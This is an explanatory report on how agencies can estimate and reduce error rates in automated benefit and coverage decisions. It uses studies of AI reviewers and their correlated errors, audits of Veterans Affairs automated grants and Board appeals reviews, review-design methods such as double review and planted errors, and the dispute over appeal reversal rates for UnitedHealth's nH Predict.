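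Liu and colleagues tested this on collections where people had judged every item, which let them compare each estimate with the true average. After they sorted the items into ten score groups, the best fixed correction of the prediction-powered type reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. In one collection, their adaptation of robust sampling beat the simple design for only 4 of the 19 question-answering systems. Another adaptive design had a lower error than a plan based on scores alone for 17 of the 19, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An agency using that design could therefore report a misleading margin of error even if its estimate improved.

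More elaborate designs can still save work in some settings. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an agency watch the estimate as reviews come in and stop when it is precise enough. The method starts with random reviews, then selects more of the cases where the human verdict is hard to predict, while giving every case some chance of selection. On one set of human preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. Ye and colleagues use each new label to learn which questions need more human answers. Compared with equal allocation, this saved up to 23% of labels in a simulation but at most 4.5% in their real survey.

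### How AI reviewers compare with a trained person

The image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks its policies. It draws a random sample that favours widely viewed and risky content. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human review.

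They also compared several AI reviewers with one trained non-expert, treating labels settled by policy experts as correct. The table shows how each AI reviewer differed from that person, in percentage points, in two policy areas. A better reviewer catches a higher share of violations and has a lower rate of false alarms (the share of acceptable content it flags).

| Reviewer | Area A: violations caught | Area A: false alarms | Area B: violations caught | Area B: false alarms |
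|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |

The three-model vote came close to the single person in area B. In area A, it caught fewer violations but raised fewer false alarms. Dobi and colleagues conclude that voting closes most of the gap between single models and a person. Their figures are less clear, because Gemini alone did better than the vote on F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right. Gemini also beat the single person on F1, by 0.2 points in one area and 2.4 in the other.

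Which AI reviewer is best depends on how common errors are. For rare violations, false alarms matter most. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the AI reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are false. A benefits agency with a 5% error rate can tolerate more false alarms, but the AI reviewer's bias will change as the error rate does. In the 2% example, the AI reviewer flags 5% of decisions, which matches the true error rate. If the decision system improved until its error rate was only 1%, the same AI reviewer would flag about 1.8%, nearly twice the true rate. The agency therefore needs new human reviews to keep the correction up to date.

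Those reviews should come from a random sample of current decisions. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company also uses a set of expert-labelled examples to compare models and improve their instructions. But the AI reviewer's error rates on hand-picked examples can differ from its rates on real cases, for instance if widely viewed content is harder to judge. Pinterest estimates the rates on real cases from its daily random sample instead.

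The experiment is limited evidence for other organisations. Pinterest keeps the absolute accuracy of its reviewers confidential, and the published differences have no margins of error, so the smallest ones may be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the instructions. In area A, GPT-5.4 caught 2 points more violations than the person when it received the complete policy document, but its false alarms also rose above the person's.

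### When the AI reviewer shares the decision system's errors

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may make the same mistakes as the decision system and so approve its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this problem when it used some models to mark other models' exam answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the marker's own company. Markers also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they could not recognise the right answers to questions they got wrong.

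Buying the AI reviewer from a different company does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

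To see how such correlations could affect a benefits agency, suppose its decision system and its AI reviewer each get 5% of 1,000,000 claims wrong, and the reviewer flags every decision that differs from its own answer.

| Correlation between their errors | Errors the AI reviewer flags | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.42 | 27,550 | 22,450 |
| 0.56 | 20,900 | 29,100 |
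| 1 (identical errors) | 0 | 50,000 |

An agency that tracked only how often AI and human verdicts differ would see 5% in every row. It has to count missed errors separately from false alarms to find out whether the AI reviewer shares the system's mistakes. (The correlations come from judging pairs of texts, so those for benefit claims could be higher or lower.)

A different type of AI reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with the decision model Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of the errors that Jev made with high confidence, even when they were told to avoid Jev's known weaknesses and given more time to reason. The study could not establish why. All the models may read criteria too literally, and some of the "errors" may be cases where the human markers disagreed with each other.

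A vote among several AI reviewers can correct errors that only a few of them make, but not errors that most of them share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

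*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that, for harmful social media posts about US elections, a vote of three models generally agreed with human labels better than single models did. A vote of five did slightly worse than a vote of three.

An agency also has to avoid treating each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of answers was better than another, using the votes of ten judges built from small open models. In up to 28% of comparisons, the result was statistically significant only if they counted every vote as independent.

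Mixing strong and weak models makes errors less correlated. In the same study, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so an agency that used one as its AI reviewer would get many false alarms. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was right on 91.5% of items by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel was right on 71.3% of items, compared with 68.0% for those three models.

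### What the human sample can repair

Shared errors do not bias the corrected estimate. If the correlation is 0.56, the AI reviewer misses 29,100 wrong decisions, and about 29 of them will be in a random human sample of 1,000. Each of the 29 enters the formula as a difference of +1, and together they correct the estimated error rate. The other 29,000 or so claimants still have a wrong decision that neither the AI reviewer nor a human reviewer has noticed.

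The decision system and the AI reviewer both got those 29 files wrong, so they are a good place to look for shared errors. If several involve the same rule, the agency can search the caseload for similar claims. The reviews can still miss errors that affect few claims. If both systems misapply a rule that affects 200 claims, there is an 82% chance that none of those claims is among the 1,000 reviews.

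The AI reviewer's flags help correct individual decisions, but people have to confirm them. In the 2% example, the AI reviewer flags 40,000 of the 50,000 errors, along with 10,000 correct decisions. Checking all 50,000 flags would take people 25,000 hours, and 10,000 errors would remain among the unflagged decisions.

The correction also assumes that the human verdict is right. If people notice only 80% of errors and raise no false alarms, the estimate will centre on 4% when the true rate is 5%, however many decisions the AI reviewer checks. When the AI reviewer correctly flags an error that a person missed, the correction counts the flag as a false alarm and subtracts it.

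## What human reviewers check, and whether review improves decisions

The estimates so far treat the reviewer's verdict as correct, or at most allow for errors that reviewers miss. But reviewers mostly look for what their agency tells them to look for, and finding an error does not help a claimant until someone corrects it. Reviews of benefits for US veterans and their families have had problems both with what reviewers were told to check and with correcting the errors they found.

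### A checklist that missed a fault in every file

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. Since about 2020, software has granted some of these claims from start to finish. It extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, then applies fixed rules. If the claim meets every rule, the software issues the decision, the payment and a letter. Otherwise the claim goes to VA staff, so the software never denies a claim.

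The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The office, which audits the department independently, started with 8,488 grants and estimated that about 8,100 were within the scope of its review. Early tests had suggested that claims involving high blood pressure were riskier, so the auditors drew a stratified sample of 80 grants from the 1,003 in which high blood pressure was a cause of death and 80 from the other 7,485. In the estimates, each sampled grant represents about 13 grants in the first group and about 94 in the second.

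The auditors then compared each file with the law and with VA's own manual. The limits in the table are at 90% confidence.

| Fault | Files with the fault, out of 160 | Estimated grants with the fault | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 | 7,969 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation that the manual then required | 159 | 8,107 | 7,881 |
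| Letter omits findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 |
| Internal summary sheet lists conditions in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 | 189 |

The office concluded that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 decisions or their letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the likely error rate when a sample has no errors, can also be used when every file in the sample has one. If all 160 files have a fault, at most about 3 in 160 of the whole group, or roughly 150 grants, are likely to be free of it.

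Most of these faults were in what VA told people, not in whether it should have paid them. The law requires VA to summarise the evidence it considered and list any findings in the claimant's favour. Those findings bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear error. Most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate, even though the software may have used other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The letters had a section for findings, but it typically referred survivors to a general attachment about the legal criteria.

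The evidence supported most of the grants. In the nine files with wrong payments, the software had granted benefits for a death unrelated to military service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out an allowance for survivors who need a caregiver. The office reported that at least 2% of decisions had such errors, worth at least $2.7 million in overpayments and underpayments. Both figures are deliberately cautious lower limits. The central estimates are 5% of decisions and $6.7 million, but nine files are too few for a precise figure, and the 90% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.5% to 9%.

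VA's own reviewers had also been checking automated decisions, but with a different checklist from the one for claims that staff decide. The staff checklist covers the summary of evidence, the research behind the decision and the decision itself. Reviewers using the automation checklist looked for data the software had extracted wrongly, departures from its programmed rules and grants it should not have made. They did not check the findings in the letter, the dates and form numbers of the evidence, or the written explanation. A reviewer could therefore complete the checklist correctly and still pass a file with several legal faults.

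VA responded that the staff checklist is meant to catch variation between people, which automation does not have. That is a good reason to review fewer automated files, but not to check less in each one. When every letter comes from the same template, a full check of one letter can reveal a fault that thousands of narrower checks would miss.

VA had known about the missing evidence since the beginning. In April 2020, an analyst reported in VA's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The team in charge closed the report that month without taking action, reasoning that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the death certificate, which together would satisfy the law. The auditors found the same omission in the decisions of 2023–24, and similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

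VA still maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law. It argues that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and allows them to appear in the letter instead of the decision. This is a weak defence of letters that list no findings. VA also questioned how the auditors knew that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had not concluded this and had only used the early tests to design the sample. VA's quality staff had agreed with the auditors about the individual errors.

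VA resolved one disagreement in March 2025, the month the auditors first presented their findings, by removing the requirement for a long explanation from its manual. Under the new manual, 159 of the 160 files would have had one fault fewer, but the letters to survivors would have been the same. The change may be reasonable, since staff often used the short form too and the auditors accept that it is enough in many cases. But the software cannot recognise cases where conflicting evidence calls for a fuller explanation.

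The VA Office of Inspector General made three recommendations. One was to revise the automation checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as other decisions. VA agreed but said the two checklists need not be identical, although the auditors had not asked for identical checklists. Another was to consult VA's lawyers about a plan VA had sent to Congress, which did not disclose that software granted some claims with no human involvement. The office closed both recommendations as implemented on 8 July 2026. The third, to make the decisions and letters comply with the law and the manual, is still listed as open. VA intends to do this in a replacement system, with a target date of 31 October 2026.

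### A natural experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A better checklist helps claimants only if the agency corrects the errors reviewers find. The strongest evidence on this point comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide appeals of VA benefits decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

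Random selection made the programme a natural experiment, because the reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike on average. If review improved decisions, veterans should have appealed the reviewed ones less often, or the court above the Board should have remanded fewer of them (sent them back for a new decision). *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups in nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. At those selection rates, there would have been roughly 30,000 to 60,000 reviewed cases, and the paper describes its estimates as precise. The result is therefore evidence that any effect was small, not just a failure to detect one.

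The comparison could miss improvements that also reached unreviewed decisions. If judges wrote every draft more carefully because any draft might be selected, or applied the lessons of one memorandum to later cases, the two groups would look the same even though the programme had worked. But the court continued to send back most of the decisions it saw, so a large benefit of this kind seems unlikely.

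Ho and colleagues argue that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The review team had to correct errors and also produce the accuracy rate by which the Board measured its own performance, so each error the lawyers recorded helped a veteran but lowered the rate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the study, reports that the Board counted errors very leniently. For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had previously run the review office, says he came to suspect that its work was not benefiting veterans.

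Lenient error counting also limits how much review can improve decisions. If reviewers find fault with 6 drafts in 100, even perfect correction leaves the other 94 unchanged. When veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

The court sees only the decisions that veterans appeal, so this does not mean that three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong. In comments that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in 2023, the Board said that veterans appealed fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court returns 80% of those, it returns about 6% of all decisions, which would be compatible with an accuracy rate of 94%. The cases that the reviewers had passed cast more doubt on the Board's figure. If veterans also appealed 8% of those and the court returned three-quarters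 of the appealed cases, nearly 6% of the decisions that the reviewers passed would come back. Adding these to the 6% in which the reviewers found errors would roughly double the error rate, without counting any errors in decisions that nobody appealed.

When the court remands a case, it sends it back to the Board for another decision without finding that the veteran should have won. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Curda (2023) reports that about three-quarters of the reasons for remand in the Board's records concerned an inadequate explanation. The Board objects that most remands result from an agreement between the parties' lawyers, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Court officials told GAO that such an agreement generally involves an admission that VA made a factual or legal error or needs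 more information. The veteran has to wait for the new decision, and in 2022 returned cases made up almost 14% of the Board's workload.

### Counting only undebatable errors

By 2022, the Board was reviewing about 300 randomly selected drafts a month. According to Curda's testimony, reviewers recorded only errors that the Board considered "undebatable". They told the judge about an error only if a majority of the review lawyers and the head of their office agreed that it was one, and the judge could ignore what they reported. Under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's target of 92%.

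The Board chose a sample size that would give an annual margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That margin applies only to the estimated rate of undebatable errors. Even reviewing every draft by the same standard would not have shown the Board how many decisions contained errors that a reasonable lawyer could dispute.

This standard is particularly unsuitable for checking consistency. Suppose two claimants have the same medical evidence, a reasonable official could decide either way, and one claimant wins while the other loses. A reviewer who records only undebatable errors must pass both decisions. To catch the inconsistency, someone must read the two files together and be allowed to report a difference between two defensible decisions.

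An agency can also count too many things as errors. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the Board for understating its accuracy by counting formatting errors that would not have led the court to return a case. An accuracy rate therefore means little unless the agency publishes its definition of an error. It also helps to report wrong outcomes, inadequate reasons and formatting errors separately, as the auditors did for the survivors' benefit.

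According to Curda's testimony, the Board did not record whether judges corrected the errors in their drafts after a review, so it could not tell how many of those errors reached veterans. One official calculated the accuracy rate for the newer procedure by hand, and nobody checked the result. When GAO asked for the underlying records for 2019 and 2020, the Board could not find them.

The Board also made little use of the patterns in its own data. Cases in which it had ruled on an issue outside its jurisdiction accounted for about 20% of recorded errors in 2020 and 2021, but only 4% in 2022. Judges may have learned to avoid the error, or reviewers may have changed what they recorded. The Board's officials did not know what had contributed to the fall.

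GAO recommended that the Board document its calculations, track whether judges correct errors, study the causes of common errors and remands, and study how to evaluate the consistency of its judges. GAO had already reported in 2002 that VA did not measure consistency, even though VA accepted that equally competent officials could read the same evidence and decide differently. The Board rejected the recommendation on consistency, arguing that it would be inappropriate to force independent judges to agree. Curda replied that a study would not force anyone to decide differently, and that large differences could reveal a misunderstanding of the law. An agency that automates its decisions cannot use the Board's argument against comparing copies of an AI model, because the copies have no judicial independence to protect.

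In January 2024, the Board arranged for more than one official to help calculate the rate. By June, it also required judges to state in writing whether they agreed with the reviewers and were addressing the error. GAO had not closed any of its four recommendations by October 2024.

### Looking for patterns at Social Security

A draft report for ACUS says that returning individual cases for correction also did little to change how SSA judges decided. By the early 2000s, according to the report, the SSA had learned that the reasons for sending back decisions stayed largely the same over the years.

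The SSA later began to look for patterns in errors, using "heat maps" that showed how common each type was across all the judges. An error that one judge kept making called for feedback to that judge, while an error that many judges made was more likely to have a common cause, such as an unclear policy. Since 2011, judges have also had a tool that shows how often reviewers agree with their decisions, compared with the rates for their office, region and country. The tool lists the reasons decisions were returned and links to training on those points.

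The SSA's drafting software, which flags more than 30 types of possible error, extends this kind of checking to decisions that no reviewer has opened. It can find faults visible in the text, such as a draft that says a claimant cannot stand for more than an hour and then lists a job that requires standing all day. Software could also have detected the missing evidence lists in the survivors' decisions. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest in The Regulatory Review that such tools may let agencies continuously evaluate all their decisions, whereas staff could review only a small sample.

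But the software is itself a checklist, and a search for contradictions within a draft will miss the error if the draft misreads a medical report and then reasons correctly from the mistake. A large number of flags also doesn't prove that decisions have improved, since staff may dismiss the flags or correct only the wording. An agency could test the effect by showing staff the flags for a random half of its drafts and comparing the final decisions with those in the other half, as the study of the Board did with human review.

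### Who reviews, and by what standard

In December 2021, ACUS adopted a recommendation on quality assurance that renewed advice from 1973. In the report behind it, Ho, Marcus and Ray explain why it is difficult to choose reviewers. Reviewers need experience of the work, the respect of the people whose decisions they check, and a willingness to judge independently. Those from the same department are likely to have the experience but may hesitate to criticise colleagues, especially senior ones who could affect their careers. Outsiders are more independent but may know less about the rules.

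Reviewers also need enough time. The report for ACUS notes that the SSA's quality staff struggled to complete reviews because of pressure to process more cases. It recommends treating review as a distinct part of the job and covering everyone who contributes to a decision, including the support staff who draft it. For an automated system, this means checking the earlier steps as well as the outcome. If the software reads "200 metres" on a scanned form as "20 metres", a reviewer who sees only the extracted data will find the decision consistent with that data and miss the error.

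No single review standard suits every agency, according to the report. A stricter standard lets fewer errors through but takes more time and, at the extreme, replaces the official's judgment with the reviewer's even where reasonable people might differ. With automated decisions, an agency can ask reviewers to record both whether the decision is defensible and whether they would have made it themselves. If reviewers often find the decision defensible but would have decided differently, the rule probably allows similar cases to be decided differently.

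### Measuring the reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other, so an agency needs to measure their performance as well as the system's. It can do this by having two people review the same file, by planting known errors, or by hiding the system's decision from some reviewers.

#### Double review

In a double review, two people check the same decisions without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they check 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and each reviewer independently notices 80% of the errors and raises no false alarms. On average, 32 of the errors would be caught by both reviewers, 16 by only one, and 2 by neither.

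| | Reviewer B finds an error | Reviewer B passes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A finds an error** | 32 | 8 |
| **Reviewer A passes the decision** | 8 | 952 |

The reviewers agree on 984 files, or 98.4%. This sounds excellent, but most decisions are right, so even careless reviewers would usually agree. If each of them picked 4% of the files at random and called those wrong, they would agree on

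0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 92.3%

of the files. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree on everything. Here it is (0.984 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.79.

Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose each reviewer notices 80% of errors but wrongly objects to 1% of correct decisions. Kappa is then 0.63 if 5% of decisions are wrong, but 0.23 if 0.5% are wrong, because false alarms make up most of the objections when errors are rare. A low kappa on a type of claim that is almost always decided correctly therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers are worse at checking those claims.

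Double review can also help estimate how many errors the reviewers miss. Reviewer A found 32 of the 40 errors that reviewer B found, which suggests that A notices about 80% of all errors. If the 40 errors A found are 80% of the total, the total is 50, and both reviewers missed two. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. With only 40 errors, however, the 95% interval for A's detection rate runs from about 65% to 90%.

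The method assumes that errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the other to find. It fails if both reviewers miss the same type of error. Two VA reviewers using the automation checklist could have agreed on every file while both overlooking the findings missing from the letters. Their kappa would have been high, and the estimated number of missed errors close to zero. Some of the second reviewers should therefore come from another team and work from the rules instead of the checklist.

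An agency that reviews 10,000 decisions a year could have a second person check 1,000 of them, which would take 500 hours, a tenth of its existing review time. When it compares similar cases, it should also look at which reviewers disagree with each other. If one reviewer is stricter than another and each reads one file of a matched pair, their verdicts may conflict even though the decision system treated both claimants alike. Having the same person read both files avoids this.

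#### Planted errors

To measure detection more directly, an agency can put decisions it knows are wrong into the reviewers' normal work. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. Reviewing 100 files takes 50 hours. Two reviewers would each have to read 2,000 files to encounter 100 natural errors at an error rate of 5%.

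The agency can then correct its estimate by dividing the recorded error rate by the detection rate. If reviewers record 400 errors in a random sample of 10,000 decisions, or 4%, and detect 80% of errors, the estimated true rate is 5%. It would be 5.6% if they detect 71% of errors and 4.6% if they detect 87%. Uncertainty about the detection rate therefore adds about as much to the margin of error as the random selection of files. An agency in this position might learn more from another 100 planted errors than from another 1,000 ordinary reviews.

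Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones, because the agency will overestimate its reviewers if the errors are too obvious. Past decisions that a court or senior official found wrong are a good source. The agency should plant some errors of each important type, including some that the current checklist doesn't cover, because the ones reviewers fail to report show where the checklist is too narrow. It should also mix in decisions that experts have confirmed are right, to measure how often reviewers flag correct decisions. Every planted file should be removed before it can trigger a letter or a payment.

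#### Review without the system's answer

Reviewers may too readily accept a plausible decision with fluent reasons, a tendency known as automation bias. To avoid this, they can decide the case from the original file before seeing the system's decision. If the two decisions differ, another person checks both against the rules, because the reviewer may be wrong.

An agency can measure how much its reviewers defer to the system by randomly assigning files to ordinary review or to blind review, in which reviewers do not see the system's answer. Suppose it assigns 5,000 files to each group. Ordinary reviewers find errors in 3.5% of files, and blind reviewers find confirmed errors in 4.5%. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. With 1,000 files in each group, the margin would be 1.7 points, and the agency could not tell whether the difference was real.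 Using planted errors requires far fewer files. If ordinary reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors and blind reviewers find 90 of 100, the difference is 20 points, with a margin of about 11.

Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to work out the answer, not just check it. It also cannot cover the written decision or the letter, since both reveal the outcome, and most of the faults in VA's survivor claims were in those two documents. The reviewer can review the case blind and still check both documents by recording an answer before opening the system's decision and letter. The agency should keep that first answer even if the reviewer later changes it, because frequent changes towards the system's answer may be a sign of deference.

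An AI reviewer's verdict can influence human reviewers in the same way. In the earlier example, where a human sample lowered the AI reviewer's estimate from 7% to 5%, the agency would have reported 7% if the human reviewers had seen the AI's verdicts and agreed with them all. Human reviewers should therefore not see the AI's verdicts until they have recorded their own. DWP similarly hides its model's risk ratings from the staff who check requests for advances.

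## Appeals as a way of finding and settling inconsistent decisions

Quality reviewers check files that their agency selects, while claimants themselves choose which decisions to appeal, often because they know the agency got a fact wrong. An appeal can correct the decision on the claimant's own claim and, if the appeal body can set precedents, settle how the agency must decide similar claims later.

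Suppose a benefit is open to people who cannot walk more than 20 metres, and copies of the decision system reach different decisions about claimants who can go further after a rest. One of these claimants appeals, and a tribunal awards her the benefit, ruling that people in her position qualify. If the ruling binds the agency, every later claimant in that position should get the benefit without appealing. If it covers only her claim, the system will go on refusing some of them, and each person refused will have to appeal separately.

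### Appeals as error correction

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Shavell (1995) argues that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistakes in their own cases. This costs little because the appeal tribunal hears only some cases. Appeals may therefore be a better investment than improving every first decision.

For example, suppose an appeal costs a claimant £50 in time and trouble, and the award is worth £1,000. If the tribunal reverses 80% of wrong refusals and 2% of correct ones, a claimant can expect to gain £800 by appealing a wrong refusal but only £20 by appealing a correct one. Only people with wrong refusals then have a reason to appeal, so almost all the refusals the tribunal reviews are wrong.

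The argument depends on claimants being able to recognise an error. This is hard when the decision letter gives no reasons, as with many of those VA sent to veterans' survivors. The burden of appealing also varies between people. If illness makes an appeal feel as bad as losing £900, even a claimant who was wrongly refused will not appeal.

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal also improves first decisions, because adjudicators want to avoid being challenged. A language model has no reputation to protect, so the threat has to influence the organisation that writes its instructions. If few people appeal, the organisation has little reason to respond. It might even take less care over first decisions because it expects appeals to catch the mistakes.

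### How a higher court chooses what to audit

Some appeal bodies choose which cases they hear. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models how the US Supreme Court makes this choice. The Court cannot study every case in depth, so it relies on the publicly visible facts, the lower court's known leanings and its decision. The lower court uses ambiguous facts to get the outcomes it prefers.

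In the model, a conservative higher court never reviews a conservative decision, whatever the facts. If a liberal court reached that decision, it probably had little choice given the facts. The higher court concentrates on liberal decisions, especially those that look suspicious based on the facts and the court that made them.

An agency that worries mainly about overpayment might audit approvals and leave refusals alone. Claimants' appeals would bring some refusals under review, but the agency would still be choosing its own audits by outcome. Spitzer and Talley, in *Judicial auditing*, find that review aimed at bias tends to depend on which way the first decision went, while review aimed at imprecision tends to treat both outcomes alike. Inconsistency between copies is a form of imprecision, so an agency looking for it should audit both approvals and refusals even-handedly.

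### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose people appeal 1% of an agency's 1,000,000 decisions and win 80% of the appeals. That makes 8,000 wrong decisions, if the appeal verdicts are right. As with risk-targeted review, the other 990,000 decisions could all be right or all be wrong, so

lowest possible error rate = a × r = 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%

highest possible error rate = a × r + (1 − a) = 0.8% + 99% = 99.8%

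where a is the share of decisions that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed.

Every row of the table fits 10,000 appeals and 8,000 reversals, so to narrow this range the agency needs to know how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one.

| Chance of appealing a wrong decision, compared with a right one | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| A quarter as high | 94% |
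| The same | 80% |
| 10 times as high | 29% |
| 76 times as high | 5% |

In the last row, people appeal 16% of wrong decisions and 0.2% of right ones. The top row is also plausible, since the people with the strongest claims to a sickness benefit may be the least able to appeal.

A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans that replace Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The insurers denied 4.1 million requests, wholly or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that the original request may have lacked required documents. Even if every reversal corrected an error, the share of wrong denials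 could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, because most denials were never appealed.

The rules for appeals also affect the reversal rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in individual plans sold on the federal marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial the insurer upholds, which may make insurers consider appeals more carefully. Two insurers with equally good first decisions could therefore have quite different reversal rates.

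Insurers only have to publish percentages, not the number of appeals. If an insurer reports that 0% of appeals succeeded, readers cannot tell whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

### The claim that nine in ten denials were reversed

People can easily mistake a reversal rate for an error rate, as in a disputed claim about one insurer's algorithm. In WLRN's 2026 interview *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, the healthcare technology expert Jude Odu cites an allegation that nine out of ten of the algorithm's predictions are reversed when patients appeal, and takes this to mean that the AI is "not doing a good job".

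The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth alleges that the companies know naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, has a "90% error rate". According to the plaintiffs, the tool predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with a database of six million other patients.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases its claim that the nH Predict model is inaccurate on appeals, alleging that they reverse over 90% of denials. It cites no data for this figure and alleges it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. It gives sources for two related figures, but neither is specific to nH Predict. A senator's statement at a hearing on Medicare Advantage is the source for a reversal rate of over 80% for denied prior authorizations.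 The other figure, an appeal rate of 0.2%, comes from a study of marketplace plans, which are a different type of insurance.

Even if patients appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of the appeals, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Among the patients named in the lawsuit, one won her appeal within a day, another lost repeatedly, and a third won once but lost when the insurer ended her coverage again. Lawyers chose these cases, so they don't show how often denials are wrong overall.

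UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the nine-in-ten claim and says the figure appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. The company told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. A statement in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* describes the tool as a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need. If the tool is not used to decide coverage, reversed denials do not measure its accuracy.

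The court has dismissed most of the claims and has not certified the case as a class action. In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those records might show how closely denials followed the predictions.

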